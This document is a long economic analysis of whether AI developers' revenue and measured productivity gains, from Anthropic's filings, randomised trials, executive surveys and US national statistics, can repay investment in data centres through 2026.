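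Leaked accounts deserve some trust. In September, newspapers obtained a draft of Anthropic's prospectus. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) gave revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and $11.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Both figures matched the published filing within rounding.

Annualised revenue needs more caution. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and the latest month of subscriptions by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026). A bank that spends $10 million in those 28 days on a one-off project to rewrite its old software therefore adds $130 million to the annualised figure, even if it never comes back. The method doesn't exaggerate revenue if customers keep spending at the same rate, and for a company growing this fast it is more up to date than last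 year's accounts.

### One dollar, three companies

A customer's dollar can appear as revenue in several companies' accounts. Suppose a user pays a developer $1.00 and the developer passes on 57 cents of it for compute, as Anthropic did over nine months. If the cloud company eventually spends 30 of those cents on chips, the total looks like this:

| Company | Revenue it reports | Where the money came from |
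|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1.00 | The user |
| Cloud company | $0.57 | The developer |
| Chip maker | $0.30 | The cloud company |
| Total | $1.87 | $1.00 of it from outside the industry |

Each company reports its own revenue correctly, but adding those revenues together overstates final spending. If the user had instead paid $1.50 to a software company that bought $1 of Claude to run its product, the four companies would report $3.37 in total, while final spending would be $1.50.

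Sales through cloud companies also make AI revenue harder to interpret. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer Claude to their own customers. Depending on the contract, accounting rules may let a reseller record the whole price as revenue or only its commission. Anthropic does not disclose how much it earns through each company or how much it pays each one. Strauss and O'Reilly want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, to ask for those figures.

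Cloud companies report most of their AI sales as part of general cloud revenue, but AI developers' bills show how large some of those sales are. About $16 billion of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is more than OpenAI's customers paid it that year. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill ran at an annual rate of $39 billion in the third quarter, though some of that went to suppliers other than the big three cloud companies.

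Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is real, but it overstates what users will pay for AI because part of the money came from OpenAI's investors. Chip sales are an even less direct measure of what users will pay. Nvidia's data centre revenue mostly reflects what cloud companies expect to sell in the future. It was $107.6 billion in Nvidia's latest quarter, more than six times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

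### What people outside the industry spend

Final spending has to be estimated. Anthropic's $80 billion a year at the end of October plus OpenAI's $35 billion a year in July comes to $115 billion a year. This total is probably a little low because OpenAI's figure is three months older.

Some of that money comes from other AI and cloud companies. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. If all five were AI or cloud companies, and nothing they bought reached an outside user, final spending would be about $95 billion. That deduction is almost certainly too large, because companies that build products on Claude sell them, often for more than they pay Anthropic. The $115 billion leaves out Google, Microsoft's own assistants, the Chinese developers and the markup software companies charge on models. If those together added a third,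 which is only a guess, the total would be about $150 billion.

Customer spending on AI in the autumn of 2026 can therefore reasonably be put at $95 billion to $150 billion a year. If developers pass on 57% of that to the owners of the chips, the owners receive $54 billion to $86 billion a year, or roughly 8% to 13% of the $640 billion a year they would need to repay the investment made up to the end of 2026.

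The true shortfall is smaller, for two reasons. Meta and Alphabet use many of their chips to choose advertisements and answer searches, and they report the resulting income as advertising revenue. Some of the equipment bought in 2026 is also not yet in use. Neither is likely to close a gap this wide, but revenue growth could. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months was 13 times what it had been a year earlier.

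### Will the revenue last?

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, so 92% of the later figure is too new to have a track record. The number of customers that had paid at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months rose from 950 to more than 11,900. Those customers paid $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each, and about 250 of them paid more than $10 million each. The rest of the twelve-month revenue, about a quarter, came from roughly 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of about $230 each.

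Existing customers account for most of the growth. Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year ago now spend, as a group, about nine times as much as they did then. If that applied to all of its customers from the third quarter of 2025, they would have spent about $12.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly three-quarters of the total. Lorica says many of them started from small amounts. A company can multiply its spending by nine when it moves from a trial to full use, but it can't do so every year.

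Anthropic's contracted future revenue had grown to $13.8 billion by the end of September, but that is less than 11 weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. The company owed $69.8 billion for compute and other commitments over the following year. In *How Anthropic makes money*, a Morningstar analyst calls the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Usage-based charges make up 79% of revenue, so customers can cut their bills by using the model less. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost, and advises others to resist long-term contracts.

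On the other hand, Anthropic's large corporate customers could spend much more. According to 许, its Fortune 500 customers spend on average less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. But that may also be little enough that their finance departments have not yet asked what they are getting for it.

Forecasts that extend AI's growth in coding to all office work are too high if coding is an exception. Lorica points out that software developers have taken up AI with unusual enthusiasm, and that companies may write more software when it becomes cheaper to write. An insurer that processes claims faster, by contrast, does not receive more of them.

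Other AI companies are risky customers because many of them compete with their supplier. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, has built its own model on top of one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Sacra also cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival legal product. But Anthropic is becoming less dependent on a few buyers. Two customers brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, while the five largest brought in 21% in the third quarter of 2026.

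A further 5% to 7% of revenue over the nine months, or about $2 billion, came from customers that Anthropic later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Anthropic will lose that revenue if it enforces its rules.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, its subscribers as a group pay more than it costs to serve them. Subscriptions bring in 21% of its revenue, and serving all customers costs about 15% of revenue. Even if subscribers accounted for that entire cost, serving them would cost about 71 cents for each dollar they pay. Some heavy users may well cost more than their subscription. But for the cost of serving customers, the figures do not support critics' common suspicion that AI companies sell below cost to attract users, who would leave if prices rose.

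Prices are falling. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so greater use added about ten times as much revenue as the cuts removed. Anthropic does not publish how many tokens it processes, so investors cannot tell how much usage grew or how much more it cost to serve customers.

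## Does AI make people more productive in controlled studies?

AI developers' revenue will last only if AI helps the people who use it. In most experiments, people with AI finish their assigned tasks faster or produce more, commonly by 15% to 50%. But experienced programmers were slower with AI in one well-known trial, and gains on individual tasks often lead to smaller gains in what an employer can sell.

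The most reliable experiments are randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who may use AI, or on which tasks. This makes the groups similar, so a difference in results should come from the AI. If workers decided for themselves, the difference might only reflect more capable workers choosing to use AI.

### Two early studies with opposite results

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company that gave an AI assistant to some agents earlier than others. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research by Imas, reports that agents resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour with the assistant. Less experienced agents gained 30% to 35%, while the most skilled gained very little and the quality of their work sometimes slipped. The assistant suited the job because it could draw on past conversations to pass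 good agents' habits on to new ones. The company did not choose at random which agents got the assistant first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial of the same size.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks of about two hours each from software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

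The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because the tools date from early 2025. The misjudgement matters more, because if experts can be wrong by about 40 percentage points about their own work, an employer should be wary of staff surveys on how much time AI saves.

### Programmers who refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect, since the margin of error ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

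METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among the participants, 30% to 50% held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

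If programmers withhold even a small share of their tasks from a trial, the trial can miss most of the gain from AI when those are the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on four-fifths of a programmer's work and 60% on the rest. The average saving is 16%, but a trial that leaves out the remaining fifth will measure only 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis by the blogger TFD (2026), fits this explanation. It found that AI sped up the whole sample by 6%, but sped up tasks on which programmers had predicted a large benefit by 12%.

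One way around the problem is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The comparison was between two models, so the gain over having no AI was presumably larger. The pilot covered only one task, which had a clear score, and AI tends to do best on tasks of that kind. Still, if a new model can make this much difference, trials of older models are a poor guide to what the latest ones can do.

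### Why results differ between workers and tasks

Less skilled people often gain the most from AI. When Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem, AI closed about three-quarters of the gap in scores between more and less educated participants. But Otis and colleagues found the reverse among 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs who had an AI adviser for five months. Strong businesses did about 15% better and weak ones 8% to 10% worse, with no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Imas summarises both trials but doesn't explain why their results differ. A plausible explanation is that the Argentine participants received a well-defined problem, while the entrepreneurs had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow.

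AI can improve people's work on some tasks and worsen it on others. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants using it worked 25% faster and produced better answers than those without AI. On tasks beyond the model's abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse, apparently because they trusted its confidently worded mistakes. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements. Those with an AI partner each made 50% more advertisements, with better text, but the images were no better and the advertisements were more alike.

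The time AI saves can also depend on the combination of job and task. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, tested an AI tool made by their employer, Figma, on 50 designers and 50 product managers. Among people who completed the tasks, those with AI took about 20% less time. Product managers saved time on the simpler tasks, while designers saved time only on the hardest one, and the designers' overall saving was not statistically significant. AI may also have changed who finished, so comparing only those people loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

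Checking AI's work also takes time, sometimes more than AI saves. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey of people who use coding agents, 18% complained about this. Trials that count output can miss the time spent checking. In three trials with nearly 5,000 programmers, Cui and colleagues found that AI increased completed code changes by 26%, but the share of software builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. AI may also make people worse at checking. Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code.

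The most convincing trial of 2026 measured quality directly. Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported breast screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI group needed 44% fewer scan readings, and screening found 338 cancers in that group compared with 262 in the other. Few office jobs have such a clear measure of good work, and this kind of specialised image analysis accounts for little of the demand for data centres.

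### Why time saved is not value created

Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week, and AI halves the time she needs for tasks that fill 20% of it. Those tasks now take four hours instead of eight, which frees 10% of her week. If she spends only half of the freed time on work her employer can use, her useful output rises by two hours' worth, or about 5%, even though she can truthfully say that AI makes her twice as fast at those tasks.

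That 5% doesn't account for the time spent checking the AI's work or the price of the AI. If she spends an hour a week checking, she frees three hours rather than four, and the gain falls to 1.5 hours. At $50 an hour, that is worth $75 a week. If the AI costs $25 a week, the employer is left with $50, or 2.5% of her pay. Even if a faster model did those tasks instantly and needed no checking, the gain would be only 10% before subtracting the price of the AI.

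People also change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pieces of code. AI then halves the time for code, so she writes eight pieces in the same four hours. She is 33% more productive measured by her old workload, which would now take six hours instead of eight, and 50% more productive measured by her new workload, which would have taken twelve hours without AI. The value of her work rises by an amount between the two, which is 41% under METR's formula. If AI makes code five times as fast to write, the three figures become 67%, 200% and 124%.

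Asking people how long today's work would have taken without AI therefore gives the highest estimate of the speedup, because it counts what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

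In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys to official records for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations. In firms that provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Yet two years after the launch of ChatGPT, the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. This suggests that the workers were not turning saved time into higher pay or shorter hours, but they may still have become more productive, with employers keeping the gain.

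Gains of 5% would contribute little towards repaying the investment in data centres. For an employee who costs $100,000 a year, 5% is worth $5,000. Chip owners need to receive $640 billion a year. If 57 cents of each dollar that customers pay developers went to chip owners, as at Anthropic, customers would have to pay about $1.1 trillion. If office workers with these costs and gains were the only source of revenue, developers would have to collect the full $5,000 for each of about 225 million of them, leaving their employers no benefit. Repayment probably requires AI to help with much more of the working week, or to do whole jobs on its own.

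### Agents that do the work themselves

Alibaba tested an agent that handles customer service chats on its own while a person supervises. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trial, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Chats became shorter on average, but customers gave much lower ratings to the kind of chat that the agent took over. Supervisors could step in successfully when the agent could not solve a problem, but they were less successful once the customer was angry, partly because they made less effort.

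The workers could give more attention to their other chats, which improved. Overall, service became faster with no material change in quality. The pay scheme may explain some of this, since workers earned a quality bonus on the other chats but were paid by volume for those the agent could handle. The trial took place in August 2024, when the agent was suitable for less than 10% of chats.

A more current test is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI can complete a paid project from start to finish. Its 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and cover several sectors of remote work. According to The Decoder, the projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's, with no partial credit.

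| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The figures up to July come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which reports 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better software around the models may account for part of the rise in July.

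An agent can go from useless to valuable quite suddenly as its success rate rises. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $600 for a project. Trying an agent first costs $20, plus $60 for someone to check the result, and if the agent fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average project costs $665, so the client is better off without AI. At 41.3%, it costs $432, a saving of 28%. The client breaks even at about 13%, which the best model passed only in July. The saving would be smaller if the checker sometimes accepted bad work.

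Doing freelance projects well does not yet make an AI agent a substitute for an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Freelance projects may be easier for AI because the client has to explain to an outsider what they want.

### From one worker to a whole firm

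A good trial can show that a particular model made particular people faster or better at a particular task, but not whether their colleagues can keep up with them. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all. Agents increased the amount of code written by 30%, but the rise in completed work was too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 12%. Code review had become the bottleneck, with reviews taking longer and more changes needing revision.

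Trials of individuals also cannot measure demand for the extra output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). More apps reached the app stores, but downloads did not rise to match.

These studies could also understate what firms will eventually gain, because trials lasting hours or weeks are too short for people to reorganise work around AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, where staff have had more practice with AI than almost anyone. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate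 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

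## Do the gains appear in company results and national statistics?

In a large international survey at the end of 2025, about nine in ten executives said they had seen no effect of AI on their company's productivity. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) has grown faster since 2023 than from 2005 to 2022, but AI probably explains only a small part of the increase. Even so, a gain large enough to repay the cost of the data centres built so far could be hard to see in national statistics.

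### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary companies. Between November 2025 and January 2026, teams at three central banks and an Australian university asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. They found that 69% of the firms used AI. Yet 89% of the executives said AI had not changed their firm's sales volume per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed the number of jobs.

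The 89% includes firms that don't use AI at all. If only users reported an effect, about one in six of them did.

Executives chose from ranges, and the researchers counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. On that basis, AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over three years. Executives expected AI to raise it by a further 1.4% over the next three (2.3% in the United States) and to reduce jobs by 0.7%. The productivity forecast depends heavily on the 12% of executives who expected a gain of more than 5%, since 60% expected no effect. If the firms of that 12% gained 20% rather than the assumed 7.5%, the average gain would be about 2.9%.

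These executives are more reliable sources than most. The survey teams confirmed many of their identities by telephone, and the executives' forecasts of their own companies' sales have usually been close to the actual figures. But they themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and they answered before most of Anthropic's growth.

### Why executives see more than their revenue shows

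*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 financial executives at American companies in late 2025 and measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. It asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. It also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. For example, if AI raised a company's revenue by 1% and cut its staff by 0.5%, the implied productivity gain is 1.5%.

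When asked directly, executives at small firms thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.7% in 2025, and those at large firms said 2.1%. Both figures are much higher than the implied gain, which averaged 0.6%.

Baslandze and colleagues think the difference is mostly due to delay, because staff are still experimenting and better products take time to bring in money. They point out that the gains executives perceived in 2025 are close to the average gain of 1.8% implied by the executives' expectations for 2026. This is some evidence of delay, but the same people supplied both figures, so optimism like that METR found among programmers could explain the match just as well.

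Competition is another possible reason, since firms that pass their savings on to customers can do more work per employee without earning more revenue.

The implied figure could also overstate the gain to the country. Gains were largest at firms that used AI to develop products or reach customers, and were not reliably linked to cutting labour costs. If those firms took customers from rivals, their revenue per worker would rise while their rivals' fell.

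Most firms were spending very little. The median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. At $357 each, it would take about three billion employees to provide the $1.1 trillion a year that customers would have to pay to cover the investment made up to the end of 2026. (Medians leave out the effect of very heavy spenders, who matter a great deal to AI developers.)

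Companies sound more enthusiastic when they talk to investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls. Managers have an obvious reason to do this while investors reward it. Profit margins are harder to improve with talk, and Slok finds that margins outside technology have not moved.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

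In August 2025, many news outlets reported that 95% of company AI pilots had failed, based on *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, an MIT project that develops technology for networks of AI agents. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. None of these was a random sample of companies.

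The 95% refers to custom or task-specific tools. NANDA counted a tool as a success only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. It found that 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had succeeded by that standard. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. A quarter of the organisations that ran one succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use.

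The numbers are also small. Five per cent of 52 organisations is fewer than three.

A company can also profit when only one in four pilots succeeds. If four pilots cost $100,000 each and one earns $1 million, the company is $600,000 ahead. NANDA's report is reasonable evidence that many companies in 2025 struggled to get results they could demonstrate from custom AI projects, which fits what executives told Yotzov and colleagues. It doesn't show that 95% of pilots fail, let alone that AI was worthless to 95% of companies.

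### Has American productivity taken off?

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the study of customer support agents, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's gains were now showing up in national data. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. Statisticians had just lowered their count of new jobs while output held up, so each hour of work must have produced more.

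His estimate was too high, partly because he expected fourth-quarter output to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7%. The first official figure was 1.4%, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) later put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1%, in a release published in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

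But he was right about the direction of the revisions. In March the BLS lowered its count of hours worked for six consecutive quarters and left its output figures unchanged, which raised its estimate of average productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. Imas, who had previously seen no sign of AI in national figures, was persuaded by the new data that the gains were starting to appear.

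Productivity has not accelerated further since then. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but that followed a weak first half.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity (BLS) | 2.5% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
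| Labour productivity (San Francisco Fed) | about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026 | 2.0% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Adjusted total factor productivity (San Francisco Fed) | 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026 | −0.42% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 |

The latest BLS figure comes from *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and the latest San Francisco Fed figures come from *Total Factor Productivity*, which the bank updated in August.

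### What the adjustment removes

Total factor productivity is output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. The San Francisco Fed's measure also excludes changes in how hard companies work their existing workers and equipment.

Suppose each driver at a delivery company delivers 20 parcels an hour. Orders pick up before Christmas, and the drivers hurry and deliver 25. Output per hour has risen by 25%, but the company has no new technology and the gain will disappear in January. If the company instead bought bigger vans, the gain might last, but it would come from extra capital. The adjusted measure is meant to leave out both effects and keep only improvements such as better route planning.

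For the year to the second quarter of 2026, the bank's figures break down like this:

2.0% (labour productivity) = 0.9% (more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce) + 1.5% (harder use of workers and equipment) − 0.4% (adjusted total factor productivity)

The last number is not proof that technology got worse. The bank has to infer effort, largely from changes in hours per worker, and any error in that estimate enters the adjusted measure with the opposite sign. The BLS makes no such adjustment, and its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports growth of 0.8% in 2025.

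Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, calculates that labour productivity grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. Growth in adjusted total factor productivity, which reflects better technology from AI or anything else, rose only from 0.5% to 0.7%, accounting for about a fifth of the pickup in labour productivity growth.

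If a data centre earns a normal return, growth accounting credits its output to capital, so total factor productivity doesn't change. Total factor productivity growth close to zero is evidence against AI making the whole economy more efficient, but the data centres could still be repaying their owners.

### Hoarded workers, immigration and AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers an explanation for faster US productivity growth that doesn't involve AI. Its paper *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and have since let their workforces shrink relative to output. Output has grown at about the same pace as before the pandemic, while growth in hours worked has slowed by 1.3 percentage points a year.

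Labour-saving AI could produce that pattern too, so CSIS compared industries. Those that had held on to the most workers through 2021 later saw the sharpest slowdown in hours worked. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries cut back on labour or became more productive.

This is good evidence that AI did not cause the early part of the pickup. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the detailed productivity data end in 2024, before coding agents became a large business. Labor hoarding is also becoming a weaker explanation, because companies have had almost five years to shed the workers they kept in 2021 and productivity is still growing by about 2% a year.

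Immigration may also have distorted the figures. The Economist notes that tighter policy has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, and so raised the average among those who remain. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* says official data may miss unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If so, statisticians are dividing output by too few hours, which overstates productivity.

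More recent industry data are mixed. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in the information sector, which includes software and media, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Li finds that professional services contributed more to national productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than in the years before the pandemic, but that information, finance and education did not, although all four use AI heavily.

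Fast growth in the information sector would not show that AI's customers are gaining, because the sector includes AI developers themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve report that these developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. A company such as Anthropic, with very high sales per employee, raises the sector's productivity whether or not its customers benefit. The researchers conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup in productivity mostly began before companies were using generative AI widely, but they expect large effects later.

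### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise gross domestic product (GDP) long before it helps anyone work better, because GDP includes construction and equipment when companies buy them. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, that data centres and related investment made up about 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025.

Such estimates overstate AI investment's contribution to growth if they don't subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million but GDP by only $40 million. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, subtract imports and find that AI-related investment still added meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, though the amount varied a lot from quarter to quarter. For the third quarter of 2026, when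 GDP grew at a 3.4% annual rate, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) found that AI investment made a large contribution before imports were subtracted and a more modest one afterward. Most of the increase in GDP growth from the previous quarter came from goods that companies had produced but not yet sold.

Using AI affects GDP differently from construction. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million for a useless AI service. The AI developer's output rises by $1 million, but the law firm has spent $1 million more to produce the same legal work, so its contribution to GDP falls by the same amount. GDP rises only if the service helps the firm handle more cases or frees people and money for something else. A construction boom can therefore support GDP growth for years whether or not customers benefit, but only while construction keeps growing.

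Gains from using AI should appear in the industries that buy it. Soto and colleagues compare industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown fastest in the most exposed group since before generative AI, and the differences between the groups have stayed fairly steady. A widening gap would be better evidence of gains from AI use.

The national accounts have no separate line for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates its effect indirectly. In the baseline model, AI raises productivity, but Highfill and Samuels, both government economists, present this as an early estimate with serious measurement problems.

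### How much has AI added so far?

The Economist estimated the national productivity gain from individual workers' use of AI. The share of American working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI makes people 15% to 30% more productive during those hours, as studies of individual tasks often find, the extra 1.6 percentage points would raise national productivity by about 0.25% to 0.5%. The Economist considers this estimate almost certainly too high, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively.

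Other methods give results of a similar size. Furman's figure comes from an interview with Yicai in July.

| Source | Period | Gain in productivity from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Three years to late 2025 | 0.29% |
| Baslandze and colleagues (implied) | 2025 | 0.6% |
| The Economist | About one year | 0.25% to 0.5%, probably less |
| Furman | Since 2019 | About 0.5% in total |

These gains fall short of a productivity boom, but the investment can pay off without one. Goldman Sachs's figures imply annual world output of about $111 trillion, so AI must be worth at least 1% of world output to its customers to justify payments of $1.1 trillion a year. Some of that value could be enjoyment at home, which productivity statistics exclude. None of the estimates in the table reaches 1%, and most of the world uses AI less than the United States does. However, the estimates mostly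 describe 2025, when customers were paying far less for AI.

A gain of 1% spread over three years would add a third of a percentage point to annual growth, not much more than the 0.2 points by which the BLS revised several years of growth in March. National statistics can therefore rule out a very large effect, but investors can't yet use them to judge whether existing data centres will pay for themselves. They should be more useful later. The $3.3 trillion to $4.4 trillion that customers might have to pay in the early 2030s is 3% to 4% of today's world output, and a gain of that size by 2032 would add at least half a point to growth every year.

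### The productivity J-curve

One theory predicts that a valuable technology will at first make productivity look worse. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in 2021 and called it the productivity J-curve.

A hypothetical insurer has 100 employees who produce $10 million of output a year. It buys AI tools and moves ten people from ordinary work to redesigning how it handles claims. Their new process is a valuable asset, like a machine, but statisticians do not count it. Half of the ten return to their old jobs in the second year and the rest in the third, when the new process is ready.

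| Year | Recorded output | Uncounted work on the new process | Recorded output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | None | $100,000 |
| First | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 |
| Second | $9.5 million | $0.5 million | $95,000 |
| Third | $11 million | None | $110,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 22% in two years, but neither figure reflects the real change. Employees are just as productive in the first year, but some of them are making something that the statistics leave out. By the third year the real improvement is 10%, which required $1.5 million of uncounted investment by the insurer.

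Furman thinks some companies are in the dip now. He told Yicai that they have hired people to work out how to use AI but aren't producing more yet. He thinks most companies have barely started, and perhaps 10% have found uses that make them much more productive.

The low spending that Baslandze and colleagues found, $357 per employee for subscriptions, is compatible with the J-curve theory because reorganising mainly takes staff time, which doesn't appear in an AI budget. To hide a 1% gain, companies would have to spend roughly 1% of working time on reorganisation, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, so 24 minutes of experiments and training is believable, but the two hours per employee needed to hide a 5% gain is not. The J-curve could therefore hide a modest benefit today, but probably not a very large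 one.

A theory that predicts poor results before good ones is hard to refute without a deadline, because its supporters can always say that the good results are still to come. If companies that reorganised around AI in 2024 and 2025 are no more productive than similar companies by 2028, the theory will look wrong for AI. It would also look doubtful if careful records of staff time showed that companies were spending very little on reorganisation, because there would then be little hidden investment to produce gains later.

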